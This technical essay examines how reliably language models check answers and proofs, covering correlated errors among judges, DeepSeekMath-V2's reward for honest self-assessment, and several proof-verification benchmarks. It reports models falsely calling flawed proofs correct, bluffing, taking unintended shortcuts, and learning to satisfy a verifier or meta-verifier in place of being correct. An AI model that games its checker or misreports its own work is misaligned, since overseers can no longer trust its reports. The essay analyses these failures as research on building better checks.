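The usual argument for using a different model as the critic is that it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the published answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A second model's mistakes may therefore become less independent as models improve.

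Agreement on wrong answers can be even higher in a narrow field. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about

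k / [1 + (k − 1)c]

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. However many similar judges someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be a matter of interpretation.

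### What a second check adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong answers, and their misses have correlation c, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + c√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

Suppose two critics each reject 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones, like the useful critic in the first section, and the pipeline approves a draft only if both critics approve it. Each critic misses 40% of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of wrong drafts get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.36, about 25% do (0.16 + 0.36 × 0.4 × 0.6). The table applies this calculation to 700 right drafts and 300 wrong ones, with the same correlation for false alarms.

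| Correlation | Wrong drafts approved | Right drafts approved | Right among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic only | 120 | 630 | 84% |
| Two critics, 0 | 48 | 567 | 92% |
| Two critics, 0.26 | 67 | 583 | 90% |
| Two critics, 0.36 | 74 | 590 | 89% |
| Two critics, 1 | 120 | 630 | 84% |

An independent second critic stops 72 of the 120 wrong drafts that passed the first, while one with a correlation of 0.36 stops only 46.

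The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' measurements on 15 open models. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activations to tell whether it treated a claim as true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within a family (9.8%), and with another kind of classifier it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within a family (8.4%).

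The formula shows why. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of wrong drafts that pass from 74 to 67. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second critic that misses 30% instead of 40% reduces it to 60. A somewhat better critic from the same family can therefore catch more wrong drafts than one from another family that is no better than the original. However, Gorbett and colleagues studied fixed claims, and a model checking its own answers may share more errors with the writer.

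A critic's average approval rate can also hide errors that repeated reviews will never catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this a blind-spot ceiling. Suppose a critic always approves 60 of the 300 wrong drafts and has a 25% chance of approving each of the other 240. It approves 120 on average, as the useful critic does. If a draft had to pass four reviews, four independent critics with that average would let through about 8 wrong drafts, while this critic reviewing four times would let through about 61.

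Choosing among different models' answers can help only when at least one of them is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. In a set of graduate-level science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, which leaves much more room for a good selection method to improve the score.

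The analysis of blind spots recommends changing the critic's model family, its kind of input or its source of evidence. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that changing the family alone may achieve little. A new source of evidence can do more, because even if both models share a wrong belief about a function, they will still get an error message when they run it.

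## Training a model to judge its own proofs

A critic has to check a proof written in ordinary language by reading it, because it can't run the proof as it could run code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to make this checking more reliable by training the model's weights, rather than changing only its instructions as a prompt optimiser would.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in training models on maths problems with numerical answers. This training rewards the right final number even if the working is faulty, and many olympiad problems ask for a proof instead of a number. When a generator had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even though a separate verifier easily found flaws. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. The generator could improve a proof once someone else had pointed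 out the faults, so its main weakness was in judging its own work.

### A verifier trained on expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from a competition maths website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and refined them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap.

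The verifier receives the problem, the proof and these scoring rules. It writes an analysis of any faults and ends with a score, s′. If the experts' score was s, the verifier's reward in training is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

so a score of 0.5 for a proof that the experts scored 0 earns half a point. A response in the wrong format earns nothing.

Expert scores are expensive, but not every task needs them. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to judge its own solutions to problems that, unlike proof problems, have reference answers, so a simple program could label each solution as right or wrong.

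Under the reward above, a verifier that scores a wrong proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. A generator that used that description to repair the proof would fix the wrong thing. Mathematicians therefore scored some of the verifier's analyses too, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

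The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to produce analyses that the meta-verifier would rate highly, so the real improvement may be smaller.

The meta-verifier also checks only the errors that a verifier reports. Under its prompt, an analysis that reports no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the R_score term penalises a verifier for approving a bad proof.

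### A reward for admitting mistakes

The generator writes a proof, Y, followed by a self-analysis, Z, which ends with the generator's own score for the proof, s′. The trained verifier then scores the proof, and this score, s, is also the reward for the proof, R_Y. The total reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z).

R_format is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-analysis. The table gives the reward when the format is right and the analysis gets full marks for any faults it reports.

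| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor faults) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A generator with a wrong proof earns 0.24 by admitting that it is wrong and nothing by claiming that it is right. Writing bad proofs and admitting it earns less than writing correct ones, because a correct proof earns 0.76 even if the generator calls it wrong. The generator's best option is to find and fix the error before it finishes. The prompt also includes a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

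The self-analysis reward affects how sure the generator has to be before it approves a proof. Suppose the proof is right with probability q and otherwise deserves a score of 0. Approving it earns 0.24q on average from the self-analysis. Rejecting it earns 0.24(1 − q)m, where m is the average rating of the faults the generator reports when the proof really is wrong. If m is 1, approving earns more whenever q is above one half, which is a low standard. A generator could approve proofs that each have a 60% chance of being right, and still be doing what the reward encourages, even though about four in ten of them would be wrong.

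The standard is even lower when the generator detects signs of an error but can't locate it. With q = 0.3 and m = 0.4, approval earns 0.072 and rejection earns 0.067, so the generator does better by approving a proof that is probably wrong. A developer who needed more trustworthy approvals could penalise false acceptances more than false alarms.

This reward scheme treats the verifier's score as the truth, so strictly speaking it trains the generator to agree with the verifier. If the verifier misses an error, a generator that also misses it earns 1, while a generator that rejects the proof because of that error earns only 0.76.

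OpenAI has tried a similar idea outside mathematics, training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) explain that the confession is a second output, rewarded only for honesty, and that a model keeps whatever reward it got for the main task. Admitting a flaw doesn't lower the reward for the proof under DeepSeek's formula either, since R_Y doesn't depend on s′. But DeepSeek adds the two parts into one reward for the whole response, so training could in principle also favour proofs that are easy to judge.

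### Labels for harder proofs

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling of these examples. The verifier analyses each new proof several times, and whenever it reports a fault, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the report is valid. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are judged valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is judged valid, the proof gets a score of 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but again give no figures.

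However, repeated analysis can't catch the kinds of error that the verifier always misses. A proof whose only fault is an error of this kind gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns that similar proofs are correct.

The generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round onwards the verifier started from a model that had learned both to write and to check proofs. The final generator could therefore check proofs as well.

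### Who graded the results

Some of DeepSeek's published results rely on its own verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of maths on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest, when each model had one attempt at each proof. The final verifier analysed each proof eight times, and a majority vote decided whether it was right. The comparison favours DeepSeek because its generator was trained to satisfy that kind of verifier and the other models weren't.

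The same verifier graded the refinement experiment. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the generator wrote a proof with a self-analysis, then received its own output and tried again. It repeated this until it gave its proof a score of 1 or reached the attempt limit. Raising the limit from one attempt to eight improved the average score substantially. Shao and colleagues also ran 32 separate chains of attempts for each problem, and the proof with the best self-assigned score scored much higher than the average proof.

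The researchers conclude that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they trained the generator to predict the verifier's score and then used the same verifier to grade it. A generator that had learned to miss every flaw the verifier misses would have scored just as well.

Experts graded the competition results, which came from a much larger search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. The program kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones in which the model had found faults. The model then wrote a new proof from each proof-analysis pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Each round produced 512 new proofs, which presumably required more than 32,000 new analyses.

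| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were good enough for gold medals. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90. The team's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. According to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, the model scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half.

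The competition results are also the best evidence that the model's approval of a proof is a sign that the proof is correct. For all 20 fully solved problems, the proof passed all 64 analyses, and on the other four the model typically identified real faults in its proofs. But 20 is a small sample, so even if all the approved proofs were correct, as many as 14% of proofs that pass all 64 analyses could be wrong.

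### What the training replaced

DeepSeek no longer needed a second model at run time, since one set of weights wrote and checked the proofs, but it still needed separate calls for the checking. Each of the 64 analyses ran separately and received only the problem, the finished proof and the scoring rules, so it worked like a critic with a fresh context. Only the self-analysis at the end of the generator's response resembles a single-agent routine, and the competition scores don't show how well it would have done alone. Shao and colleagues also didn't compare self-analysis with separate checks by the same model on the same proofs. The training depended throughout on outside judgement, first from mathematicians and then from models trained on the mathematicians' scores.

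Google DeepMind's maths agent, Aletheia, also has a separate checking step. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that a model notices flaws it had overlooked when they separate the solution from the reasoning that produced it and use suitable prompts. They suggest that training may reward models for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong solution seem better supported than it is. DeepSeek's reward for honest self-assessment addresses the bluffing, and a separate call addresses the misleading reasoning, so it could make sense to use both. Aletheia's checks also led it to withhold answers. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were right.

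A strong prover may not need the honesty reward. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with DeepSeek's formula but changed the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, so the generator earned nothing for judging itself. Official graders gave a system built from this version and two others 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The team didn't train a matching model with the honesty reward, so the reward's effect remains unknown.

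A model can also check and revise its proofs without any change to its weights. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a loop that does this using only prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2.

### How strict a trained verifier becomes

Moshkov and colleagues measured how well different versions of Nemotron verified proofs. They used 300 proofs from their own system and had a jury of three other companies' models decide which were right. A panel approved a proof only if it received full marks in enough separate judgements. A value of 1 in the last column would mean that approval gives no information about whether a proof is right.

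| Panel and rule | Wrong proofs approved | Right proofs rejected | How many times likelier a right proof is to be approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained by reinforcement to write proofs, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on examples of writing and checking proofs, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |
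| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 2.4 |

The strictest panel rejects four out of five correct proofs, which would be too strict for grading students but suits this search. Rejecting a correct proof only delays the search, because the proof stays available for later revision. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it can end the search.

The figure of 17 is based on only two false acceptances. One of the accepted proofs had a minor gap. The other used an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its result. All three versions of Nemotron gave this second proof full marks in all eight of their judgements, so more votes from the same models would not have caught the error.

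The jury also misses some errors. At IMO 2026, both the jury and the system's own verifier gave a total of about 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. The difference came entirely from two problems where the model judges gave too much credit to proofs worth only one point each. The table treats the jury's verdicts as correct, so it can't show such errors.

Formal proof avoids the problem by having a program check each step instead of relying on a model's judgement. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Rethlas writes and checks a proof in ordinary language, and a second agent, Archon, translates the result into Lean, a formal language that allows this kind of checking. Rethlas still has a separate verifier. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Rethlas's generator keeps one continuous context so that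 it retains its failed approaches, while the verifier starts with a new context for each submission and never receives the generator's reasoning. Once Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

### Judging university-level proofs

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers more advanced work, with 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians judged each proof and marked its errors, and 11 models were then asked to do the same. All the models in the table now have successors.

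| Model | Valid proofs approved | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Opus 4.8 approved 62% of the invalid proofs, so its approval was only about 1.6 times as likely for a valid proof as for an invalid one. For GPT-5.5 the ratio was 3.0. But about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with reasons that didn't match the experts' analysis, and a generator that tried to act on them could easily have repaired the wrong step. (These proofs are harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues chose ones on which another model's verdicts had varied.)

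Models that wrote proofs well didn't always judge them well. Opus 4.8 ranked second to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs but was among the most lenient judges. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions and choices of notation. It also approved 112 invalid proofs, most of which contained faulty reasoning of a kind it seldom produced in its own proofs.

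Training greatly improved proof judging. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller model, on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, then tested it on 94 proofs not used in training. Before training, the model approved 76.1% of valid proofs and rejected 51.6% of invalid ones. The final verifier, which approves a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it, approved 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones. A single GPT-5.5 judge approved 63.2% of valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of invalid ones.

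Part of the improvement came from rewarding the verifier for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. This raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, which supports DeepSeek's decision to train a meta-verifier. However, the test set is small, and the verifier may have trained on other proofs of the same problems, so it might do less well on new problems.

### Training one model on debates

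Training can also give one model the benefit of several agents without teaching it to judge anything. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had small models debate maths and science questions. Each agent had to look for a possible error in its own answer and criticise the others' reasoning. It could change its answer only if it added a new step. The debate ended when all the agents agreed or, if they still disagreed after five rounds, with a majority vote.

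They then trained a single model on the results, without supplying the right answers. The model earned 2 points for giving the same final answer as the group, and up to half a point each for correct format and brevity.

On GSM-Plus, a harder version of the grade-school maths problems used earlier, the six models averaged 57.6% before training. Debates among three agents averaged 64.1%, and the trained models averaged 66.5% with one call each. The debaters had not had this training, so the 2.4-point lead doesn't show that one agent is better than three. But the trained models kept the debate's gain with a fraction of the computation at run time. Training didn't always help. One Qwen model fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on the original problems, and a second round of training usually improved scores little or lowered them slightly.

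The reward has the same weakness as DeepSeek's automatic labels, because when the group agrees on a wrong answer, the model learns to give that answer. The trained model also gives the user a single answer, with no verdict on its own work. In the original debates, a user could see whether the agents had agreed at once or were still split after five rounds, and treat a split as a reason to check the answer.
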